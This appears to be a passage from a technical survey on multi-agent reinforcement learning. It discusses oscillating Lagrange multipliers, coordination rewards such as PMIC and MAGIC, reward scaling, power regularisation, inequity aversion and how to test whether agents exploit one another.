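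A smaller step slows the spiral but does not stop it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that simultaneous updates diverge in games of this form at any step size. If the two sides take turns updating, each responding to the other's latest value, the swings stay bounded when the step is small enough. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that these alternating updates still never settle on the solution, although their average approaches it.

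Training can therefore meet a threshold on average even if the final policy does not. If C swings between 0 and 0.6, its average may be 0.3, but its final value depends on where in the cycle training stops. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) raises the same problem for language models trained under constraints. It proposes "optimistic" updates, which use recent changes to anticipate the next one, and proves that in an idealised setting the policy itself converges to the solution.

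The example is an extreme case because the agent's return changes linearly with coordination. In many real tasks, each further unit of coordination reduces the return by more than the last, which damps the swings.

### Damping the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) took a remedy from control engineering in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They studied simulated robots that had to reach goals while keeping the cost of touching hazards below a limit. With the standard multiplier, they saw overshoot or oscillation in most environments. The multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as in the example above.

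The standard update adds up all past violations. Stooke and colleagues added one term for the present violation and another for how quickly the violation is growing. For a minimum level of coordination, their rule becomes

$$\mu=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,(\kappa-C)+K_I\,I+K_D\,F\big)$$

Here I is the accumulated shortfall, F is how far C has fallen since the last update (zero if it has risen), and the three K's are strengths that the designer chooses. The K_P term weakens the incentive as soon as C approaches κ, without waiting for the accumulated shortfall to run down. The K_D term responds to a fall in C before C crosses the threshold.

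Adding the K_P term to the earlier example, with K_P = 1 and η = 0.1, changes the factor per update from 1.005 to about 0.954, so the distance from the solution halves in about 15 updates instead of doubling in about 139.

In the robot experiments, the K_P term removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of settings while returns stayed high. In a difficult task with a four-legged robot, it damped the oscillation at all four cost limits tested. The K_D term also prevented overshoot. Making the standard multiplier react faster reduced the oscillation, but it also made the multiplier jump between extremes and lowered returns.

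*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) notes that only empirical evidence had supported this kind of damping, with no guarantee of convergence. As its title indicates, the paper connects damping to the augmented Lagrangian method, an older method that combines a multiplier with a squared penalty for violating the constraint.

The robot experiments had only one learner. When several agents learn together, C also changes whenever a partner's policy changes, so settings that damp the multiplier for one agent may not work for a group.

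### Constraints with several agents

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) applies constraints to teams of up to ten agents that must spread out over landmarks without colliding. For every pair of agents, the agents learn one estimate of how much task reward an action will bring and another of how well it will satisfy the constraint. They then choose actions using the first estimate plus the multiplier times the second.

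Suppose one action scores 10 for the task and −5 for the constraint, while another scores 9 and −1. With a multiplier of 0, the agents choose the first action. With a multiplier of 0.5, the totals are 7.5 and 8.5, so they choose the second. Because the estimates are separate, the designer can change the multiplier after training and see how much task reward the agents lose under a stricter requirement. In the experiments, the resulting trade-offs were better than those of five other methods that needed a separately trained model for each balance between task and constraint.

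During training, *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives each agent its own multiplier, which rises when that agent falls short of the threshold. The agents use the average of these multipliers to choose actions. Without a link of this kind, a team can break a shared constraint even though each agent is trying to satisfy its own version of it.

The method constrains collisions rather than coordination, and two of its assumptions would cause problems if it were used to set a coordination threshold. One is that each agent's movement depends only on its own state and action, which excludes tasks such as Compromise, where a spring lets one agent drag the other.

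The other assumption is that some policy can strictly exceed the threshold. Two actions can carry at most 1 bit of mutual information, so C can never exceed a threshold of κ = 1. The multiplier can therefore never fall, and every small shortfall raises it. Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by 1 + μ to keep updates a steady size. With that rule, the task reward would count for only 1 per cent of the objective once μ reached 99. A maximal threshold could therefore make agents neglect the task, as the second prediction suggests, but because of how the threshold is enforced rather than because of coordination itself.

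If agents choose their actions separately and C is the mutual information between those actions given the state, C is always zero, so no positive threshold can be met. The multiplier would rise at every update, and its only effect would be to amplify errors in the estimate of C.

### Policies that chase each other

Learning agents can also oscillate without a threshold or any coordination term. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Whenever one player starts to favour heads, the other gains by changing its policy, and the first then gains by changing again. If both players update their probabilities by gradient steps at the same time, the updates near the equilibrium have the same form as those of x and m, and they also spiral outwards.

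*An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2026) examines how policies move during training in four two-player games and a landmark-covering task for three agents. One of its measures is the dimension of the path the policies trace, which is close to 0 if the policies settle at a point and close to 1 if they keep going round a loop.

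| Game | Dimension of the path |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.44 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.63 |
| Chicken | 0.76 |
| Matching Pennies | 1.15 |
| Covering landmarks | 0.44 |

The researchers conclude that policies settled in the Prisoner's Dilemma and cycled in Matching Pennies. In one set of Prisoner's Dilemma runs, they settled mostly near mutual defection. In the landmark task, the researchers found a noisy cycle around a fairly stable joint policy. Policies can therefore keep changing even in a fully cooperative game, though much less regularly than in a game of pure conflict.

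Training settings also mattered. Matching Pennies cycled less when agents gave more weight to future rewards. Policies settled when exploration fell to zero by the end of training, but kept cycling when a small amount of exploration remained. Rudd-Jones and colleagues suggest using such measures to steer training towards stable behaviour, but have not tested this.

Larger groups can move in and out of coordination. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) trained agents to reach a single goal on a grid. Sixteen agents on a 16 × 16 grid quickly learned to arrive at about the same time. When 18 agents trained on a 24 × 24 grid, their coordination repeatedly collapsed and recovered.

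Yamaguchi attributes the cycles to each agent's changing policy, which alters the results of the other agents' actions. When Yamaguchi removed the labels that let agents behave differently, this source of instability disappeared, but the agents still did not coordinate stably. The paper calls the learners independent, but they all shared one network, so the result may not carry over to agents with separate networks.

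Given these studies, a graph of C that swings during training is not enough to confirm the second prediction. An experimenter would also need to train a comparison group on the same task without the coordination term, to see how much the policies oscillate anyway.

### When rewards change scale

A fixed weight or penalty can become ineffective if the task rewards change in size. In the example of the agent that can work alone, λ = 2 is enough to enforce the threshold while work earns 1 point. If work starts to earn 3, neither penalty is large enough, and the agent never visits its partner. The threshold is still 0.3, and an adjustable multiplier could enforce it by rising from 1 to 3.

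But a multiplier's settings also depend on the scale of rewards. Stooke and colleagues point out that if rewards become ten times larger, the multiplier's starting value and all the coefficients in its update rule must too, or training will behave differently. The balance between reward and constraint can also shift within a single run as an agent learns to earn more. They therefore rescale the constraint's gradient at each update to match the size of the reward's gradient. With this change, training was nearly identical when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10.

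Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, studied the same problem in methods where agents reward or penalise one another to encourage cooperation. In one of these, MATE, agents exchange tokens with a fixed value x. Using the payoff letters introduced earlier, cooperation is in each player's interest in a prisoner's dilemma only if

$$x\ge\max\Big(P-S,\;\frac{T-R}{3}\Big)$$

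With R = −1, T = 0, S = −3 and P = −2, a token worth 1 is enough. If all the payoffs triple, the players face the same dilemma, but the token must be worth 3.

Normalising the rewards does not solve this. Altmann and colleagues explain that normalisation keeps learning updates the same when rewards change scale but does not preserve the ratio between rewards and fixed incentives.

Their method, DRIVE, replaces fixed incentives with differences between agents' rewards. At each step:

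1. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
3. The program adds the lowest difference to the first agent's reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has sent from its own.

Suppose a player defects and earns 5 while its partner keeps cooperating and averages 0. Adding the difference of −5 to the defector's reward leaves it with 0, while the partner ends up with 5. Mutual cooperation still earns each player 3, so the defector would have done better by cooperating. If all the rewards become ten times larger, the difference does too, and cooperation remains the better choice.

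Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two versions of the Coin Game and a 12-agent version of Harvest. They changed the scale of rewards during training in four ways: a steady rise, a gradual decay, sudden steps and irregular waves. DRIVE maintained its level of cooperation under the first three. Under the irregular waves, cooperation dipped when rewards came close to zero, then quickly recovered. MATE, with its token fixed at 1, maintained cooperation only in Harvest, and only when rewards rose steadily.

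DRIVE does not measure coordination, so it does not show how a coordination threshold would behave under changing rewards. It also depends on honest reports, because an agent that sends back a false difference can cause another to be penalised unfairly. If no agent takes part, DRIVE becomes ordinary self-interested learning. But unlike a threshold on mutual information, DRIVE's incentive depends on who is gaining and who is losing.

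## Rewarding only useful coordination and limiting harm to partners

A weight or threshold on coordination applies equally to good and bad coordination. Some newer methods therefore reward coordination only when the team does well. This was a response to teams that coordinated well but on the wrong thing. Other methods account for the partner's own reward, or for how much harm one agent could do to another.

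### The Wildlife Rescue game

Li, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *PMIC*, demonstrated the problem in a game where two agents try to rescue a tiger, a deer or a cat. An agent that reaches an animal can hold it for a short time while its partner catches up. At the end of the game, both agents receive the same reward, which depends on what each has caught:

| | Agent 2: tiger | Agent 2: deer | Agent 2: cat | Agent 2: nothing |
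|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: tiger** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| **Agent 1: deer** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −30 |
| **Agent 1: cat** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: nothing** | −30 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The reward is highest when both agents catch the tiger, but their early experience tends to lead them away from it. If agent 2 ends in each column equally often, agent 1 averages 2.75 points with the cat, −11.75 with the deer and −12.25 with the tiger. Both agents are therefore likely to learn to go for the cat. From there, one agent can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to the deer, and the other can then raise it to 7 by doing the same. Moving from the deer to the tiger is much harder, because an agent that switches alone lowers the reward from 7 to −30. If its partner always goes for either the deer or the tiger, switching raises the average reward only when the partner already chooses the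 tiger more than 47 per cent of the time.

A reward for mutual information can make it even harder for agents to stop hunting the deer. The agents receive it for a strong link between their actions, whichever animal they catch, and an agent that tries something new weakens that link.

Li and colleagues trained agents with SIC and VM3-AC, the two methods described earlier that use shared random signals. These agents settled on inferior catches more often than agents trained with the researchers' own method, PMIC. The measures that SIC and VM3-AC use could give pairs that caught the deer or the cat a higher coordination score than pairs that caught the tiger.

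### PMIC

PMIC (Progressive Mutual Information Collaboration) raises mutual information in episodes with high returns and lowers it in episodes with low returns. Its measure is

$$I(s;u)=H(u)-H(u\mid s)$$

where s is the state and u is the joint action of the whole team. The measure is high if the team acts differently in different states but predictably in each one. It needs no shared random signal, but like ordinary mutual information, it can be high because agents respond to a shared cause rather than to each other.

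Training works as follows:

1. After each episode, the program compares the team's return with the recent average and with the lowest return in a store of good episodes.
2. If the return beats both, the episode goes into the good store. Otherwise it goes into a second store, which keeps the most recent poor episodes.
3. One network learns to estimate mutual information from the good store, and another learns from the poor store.
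4. At each step, the program adds α times the first estimate to the team's reward and subtracts β times the second.

The standard for a good episode rises as the team improves. While the agents mostly catch the cat for 5 points, an episode in which both catch the deer for 7 counts as good. Once they catch the deer every time, 7 points no longer beats the average, so the episode goes into the poor store and the program discourages behaviour it previously encouraged.

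Li and colleagues tested the two parts separately. When they trained the first network on episodes in which both agents caught the tiger, new agents quickly learned to do the same. When they used episodes in which both caught the cat, new agents settled for the cat. In another test, they began lowering the mutual information of a team stuck on an inferior catch after 2 million steps, and its reward gradually rose. The two parts worked better together than either did alone.

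PMIC also did better than SIC, VM3-AC and several other methods on six simple simulated tasks and two robot-control tasks. In a pursuit game with 24 predators, only PMIC and VM3-AC learned to work together, and VM3-AC took three times as long. But the results depended heavily on α and β, and the best values ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1 across tasks.

### MAGIC

A good episode can still contain moments when one agent hinders another. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates influence at each step. In one example, a predator steps aside so that its teammate can reach a better position a few steps later. A measure of immediate influence would miss this, but would reward a predator that blocked its teammate's path and let the prey escape.

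MAGIC calculates an extra reward for each agent in four stages:

1. The program takes a moment from training and replaces the agent's action with 64 alternatives, keeping the state and the other agents' actions the same.
2. A learned model of the game predicts the next three steps for the real action and for each alternative. After the first step, every agent follows its current policy.
3. The program measures how far the teammates' predicted futures differ from those under the real action. The average difference is the agent's influence, c.
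4. It multiplies c by a gate, κ, and a weight, λ, and adds the result to the agent's reward.

The gate depends on whether the team did better than expected:

$$A=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s),\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar A}}$$

V is the task return the team can expect from a state, and Ā is A rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If γ = 0.95 and the team expects 10 points both before and after a step that earns 1 point, then A = 1 + 0.95 × 10 − 10 = 0.5, so the step went slightly better than expected.

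The gate never reaches zero. It is 0.5 for an average step, 0.27 for a step one standard deviation below average and 0.12 for a step two standard deviations below. Influence that hurts the team therefore still earns a reward, though a smaller one.

Yu and colleagues compared MAGIC with SCIC, an earlier method that rewards influence over a single step. MAGIC's average final return was 26.9 per cent higher across three simple simulated tasks. On six StarCraft maps, its average win rate was 86.0 per cent, compared with 78.1 per cent for SCIC, a relative gain of 10.1 per cent. Each result averages five training runs.

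A separate gate opens according to how much the agent's own action raised the team's expected return. The table shows how much this gate contributed.

| Version | Return in the pursuit task | Win rate on one StarCraft map |
|---|---|---|
| No influence reward | 34.1 | 54.8% |
| Influence without a gate | 47.3 | 77.5% |
| A separate gate for each agent | 55.9 | 80.5% |
| One gate for the whole team | 57.6 | 83.4% |

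The gate helped, but more than half of the improvement in each task came without it, so influence must have been useful fairly often. The difference between the two kinds of gate is too small to show which is better.

Predicting further ahead helped only up to a point. Across three StarCraft maps, the average win rate was 82.5 per cent when the model predicted one step ahead and 88.8 per cent when it predicted three. At ten steps it fell to 68.2 per cent, below the 75.6 per cent for agents with no influence reward, because the model's predictions were too inaccurate.

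These experiments also test PMIC further. It did better than the basic algorithm in the pursuit task, 44.6 to 34.1, but on only one of the six StarCraft maps. Sorting episodes by return therefore does not reliably improve performance across tasks.

### Why a gate on return does not prevent exploitation

In PMIC and MAGIC, teammates share the task reward, so none can gain at another's expense. If a designer used the same kind of gate in a mixed-motive game, the result would depend on whose return controlled the gate.

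Suppose two agents each expect 3 points, and one then influences the other. The table shows whether each of three possible gates would open, treating gates as either open or closed.

| Result for the agent and its partner | Gate on the total | Gate on the agent's return | Gate on the partner's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | Open | Open | Open |
| 7 and 0 | Open | Open | Closed |
| 5 and 0 | Closed | Open | Closed |
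| 0 and 5 | Closed | Closed | Open |

A gate on the total opens in the second row, even though the partner has lost everything. In some Harvest runs, for example, the total was very high while one agent collected no apples, so such a gate could reward an agent for driving another out of the orchard.

A gate on the agent's own return is worse, because it also opens when exploitation lowers the total return. A gate on the partner's return avoids both problems but rewards the agent for letting itself be exploited. Only a gate that required both agents' returns to rise would open in the first row alone.

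Even a gate that requires the partner to do better than expected could fail over time, because the partner's expectations adjust to its past returns. If an agent has left its partner with nothing for a thousand steps, the partner's expected return falls close to zero, and half a point then counts as an improvement. To detect steady exploitation, a designer needs a fixed standard, such as what the partner would earn under mutual cooperation.

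### Influence weighted by the partner's reward

PIMAEX, the method from Kölle and colleagues that combines influence with curiosity, includes the partner's reward directly. In one version, the extra reward for agent j is

$$\beta\sum_{k\neq j}PI_{j\to k}\,r_k$$

where PI is how much j's message changes k's action probabilities and r_k is k's reward. That reward includes points from the task and a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. If the influence is 0.5 and the partner earns 2 points, the product is 1. If the partner loses 2 points, it is −1.

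Kölle and colleagues tested the method in a game with four agents. Each agent has its own supply of items and earns a point for every item it consumes. It can instead explore, which earns nothing at the time but eventually speeds up production for everyone. Exploration is certain to succeed only if at least two agents do it at once.

This version earned the highest total return of all the methods tested, but two of the agents did most of the exploring while the other two mostly consumed. This may have been a useful division of labour, since the explorers also benefited from faster production, or it may have been free-riding, and the total return isn't enough to tell which.

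A more basic weakness of the formula is that it uses the partner's reward rather than how much the influence added to it. In the earlier Chicken example, a speaker that went straight three times out of four left its listener with an average of 1.75 points instead of 3. The listener's reward was still positive every time, so with β = 1 the formula would give the speaker an average extra reward of 0.75 × 0.42 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 × 4 = 2.31 points. If both always swerved, there would be no influence and no extra reward.

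Calculating this term requires the partner's reward and its action probabilities with and without the message. An agent can still exploit a partner whose reward stays above zero.

### Reciprocating good and bad influence

Zhou and colleagues criticised the influence reward for ignoring how a partner's behaviour changes. They designed agents called Reciprocators, which learn to help partners that have helped them and to harm partners that have harmed them.

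The method first measures how an agent's action changes another agent's expected return, compared with what the first agent usually does. It then keeps a running balance for each partner:

$$B_t=B_{t-1}+V_{\text{partner}\to\text{self}}-V_{\text{self}\to\text{partner}}$$

The V terms are the two agents' effects on each other's expected return at step t. The Reciprocator's extra reward is its own effect on the partner multiplied by B from the previous step.

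For example, if a partner raises the Reciprocator's expected return by 2 points, the balance becomes 2. If the Reciprocator then raises the partner's expected return by 1.5, it earns an extra 2 × 1.5 = 3 points and the balance falls to 0.5. If it instead lowers the partner's return by 1.5, it loses 3 points. With a balance of −2, the signs reverse, so the Reciprocator earns the reward by harming the partner.

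Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators against naive learners, LOLA and M-FOS in the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per step and mutual defection gives each −2.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's return | Second agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Naive learner | M-FOS | −1.88 | −0.65 |
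| Naive learner | Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.03 |
| Reciprocator | LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 |
| Reciprocator | M-FOS | −1.06 | −0.98 |

The Reciprocator led a naive learner to cooperate without taking much more for itself. M-FOS gained a slight advantage over the Reciprocator, but a far smaller one than it gained over the naive learner. Two Reciprocators also learned to cooperate in the Coin Game.

Cooperation was less stable when agents learned from sampled play instead of exact calculations. As a naive learner settled into cooperating, its actions came to match what the Reciprocator expected. The balance then shrank, the task reward outweighed the extra reward, and the Reciprocator began to defect. This lowered the partner's return and eventually made the extra reward negative, which pushed the Reciprocator back to cooperation. The partner was exploited for part of each cycle.

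The cycle shows how a standard based on usual behaviour can fail. Zhou and colleagues update the Reciprocator's standard slowly, using older episodes as well as recent ones, so that an opponent cannot lower it quickly. An opponent can still lower it over time.

A Reciprocator must observe the state of the game and every agent's actions and rewards. Outside a simulation, it would have to estimate a partner's rewards, and a wrong estimate could make it punish a partner that had tried to help.

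### Limiting the power of partners

A team can perform well while each member remains highly vulnerable to another's failure. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2023) give the example of an assembly line, which produces more than its workers would separately but stops if any one worker stops. They propose a term that penalises an agent for this dependence on others.

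They define agent j's power over agent i as the most that j could lower i's expected return by changing a single action:

$$\text{power}(i,j\mid s)=Q_i(s,\pi)-\min_{a_j}Q_i(s,a_j,\pi_{-j})$$

Here Q_i is agent i's expected return. In the first term, all agents follow their usual policies, π. In the second, j takes the action worst for i while the others act as usual, and j then returns to its usual policy. With two agents, agent i maximises its task return minus λ times the sum of this power over all steps. With more agents, Li and Dennis average this power across the other agents.

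In one small game, a risky action earns 3 points but lets the partner reduce this to 0. A safe action always earns 2. The risky action is therefore worth 3 − 3λ, and an agent should choose the safe one if λ is above 1/3.

The term applies in every state, including those that agents reach only after a mistake. If it applied only at the start, agents would stop guarding against a partner once that partner had failed, which is when they have the most reason to be careful.

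Li and Dennis prove that every finite Markov game has an equilibrium under this objective. The standard theorem does not apply directly because the penalty depends on the policies. They therefore construct a second game in which, with probability λ, an adversary takes over one partner for a single random step. An agent's expected return in this game equals its return in the original game minus the power penalty. The standard theorem applies to the second game, so the original also has an equilibrium.

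The proof also suggests training agents by occasionally replacing a partner's action with a harmful one. A second method calculates the power at each step and subtracts it from the reward.

The researchers tested both in a cooking game where two agents make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. The agents can use a nearby shared pot or private pots further away, but in the shared pot one agent can ruin the other's soup by adding the wrong ingredient.

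| Training | Task reward | Power over agent 1 | Power over agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Occasional harmful actions | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Power subtracted from reward | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |

With the power penalty in the reward, agents gave up about 10 per cent of the task reward and reduced their partners' power over them by about 60 per cent. In a second version, mixing ingredients caused an explosion that lost 100,000 points. Subtracting power from the reward, with a weight λ of 0.0001, kept average power below 140. Introducing occasional harmful actions during training did not solve the problem, because they were too rare for agents to have many chances to learn from them.

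The theorem covers games with separate rewards, but the experiments did not include any. The prisoner's dilemma is one such game, and the power penalty can discourage cooperation in it. With the earlier payoffs, two players who cooperate in a single round each get 3 points, but either could reduce the other to 0 by defecting, so each has a power of 3 over the other. If one player is already defecting against a cooperator, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector cannot make this worse, so the defector's power is zero. The term therefore penalises trust between cooperators but not exploitation that is already happening. If λ is above 2/3, mutual cooperation scores lower than mutual defection.

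The term limits what a partner could do in future rather than what it is doing now. Each agent calculates the penalty from its own return, but the method that subtracts power also needs a simulator that can go back to the same moment and try a different action.

### Penalising unequal rewards

The most direct way to account for who gains is to compare rewards. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted an older model from behavioural economics. With N agents, agent i's reward becomes

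$$u_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

The α term penalises an agent for earning less than others, and the β term penalises it for earning more. Hughes and colleagues loosely compare these terms to envy and guilt. Because agents may earn rewards at different times, the method compares running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less. Every agent must be able to see everyone's total.

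In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the β term reduces the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 5 − 5β. This is less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation if β is above 0.4.

The two terms helped in different games. In Cleanup, where agents must clean a river so that apples can grow, the α term did not increase cooperation, but the β term did. It almost immediately penalised an agent that stayed in the orchard and earned more than the cleaners, so the agent did not have to learn how a dirty river would affect everyone later.

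In Harvest, the β term helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it. The α term helped much more and worked even when only one agent had it. That agent had a reason to fine others who picked too many apples, which discouraged overpicking.

An agent with only the β term can still be exploited, because it receives no penalty for earning less than its partner. An agent with only the α term may harm a partner that has done nothing wrong. With two agents and α = 5, an agent that is behind gains from giving up 1 point to make its partner lose 2, even if the partner earned more by being better at the game. Both terms are zero when everyone does equally badly, so equal rewards do not guarantee cooperation.

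### Different ideas of a fair split

Equality is only one idea of fairness, and agents trained on different ideas may fail to cooperate. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 points and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

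| Principle | What the players do | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Always choose Bach | 4 | 1 |
| Highest return for whoever gets less | Always choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 |
| Highest product of the two returns | Follow a shared coin toss | 3 | 1.5 |

Each principle is reasonable and treats the players impartially. But under the definition of exploitation used here, whether player 2 is exploited when both choose Bach depends on which outcome counts as mutual cooperation. Player 2 gets 1 point, which is what it should get under the first principle but less than it would get under the other two.

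In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues trained agents to follow a principle and punish partners that departed from it. When both agents maximised the total, they averaged 3.97 and 1.01 points per step. When both were inequality-averse, they earned 2 each. When one agent of each kind was paired, both earned 0. Each had learned to cooperate but treated its partner's form of cooperation as defection.

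One solution is to train agents that accept more than one principle. Stastny and colleagues found that this significantly increased cooperation, but it also allows partners to exploit these agents. If both players accept either concert and choose between the two at random, player 1 averages 3 points and player 2 averages 1.5. If player 1 accepts only Bach and player 2 remains flexible, they always choose Bach, and player 1 gets 4. But if both players insist on their favourite, they get nothing. An agent therefore has to balance the risk of being exploited against the risk of failing to agree.

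### How to test for exploitation

The most basic test is to report each agent's return separately, but averaging those returns across training runs can hide inequality. If agent 1 earns 5 points and agent 2 earns 1 in half of the runs, and they swap places in the other half, both average 3. Researchers should therefore also report the gap between the agents within each run, as Roy and colleagues did in the Compromise task, where one agent came to dominate the other. They should measure this gap throughout training, since one agent may dominate only for a time.

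A gap between the agents' returns does not prove exploitation, because one agent may be more skilled or have an easier task. Researchers need to compare the partner's return with what it would get under mutual cooperation, and say which cooperative outcome they are using as the baseline. They should also train agents in the same game without the coordination term. If the same gap appears, the term is probably not the cause.

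Agents should also play with partners they did not train with. Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents in the concert game. Partners from the same training run averaged 2.69 and 1.34 points. When the researchers paired agents from different runs, the averages fell to 1.30 and 0.70, even though all the agents had learned with the same method.

Different partners can reveal different problems:

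- **A partner that always cooperates** shows whether the agent takes advantage of it.
- **A selfish partner that keeps learning** shows whether the agent itself is easy to exploit.
- **A partner trained on another idea of fairness** shows whether the two can still reach an agreement.
- **A partner trained without the coordination term** shows whether the agent's behaviour depends on others having the same term.

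Tests with people also matter, because a designer cannot add a term to a person's objective or inspect their policy. The experiments on PMIC, MAGIC, PIMAEX, power regularisation and Reciprocators used simulated partners, so they do not show how these methods would affect people.

In a study with people, each participant could play with one agent that has the coordination term and another that does not, in random order. The researchers would record the participant's points separately from the agent's. They would also need to ask what split the participant considers fair, since the evidence on which principles people prefer is inconclusive, according to Stastny and colleagues. Points may not reflect other burdens on the participant, such as the effort of constantly adjusting to an agent that never adjusts in return.
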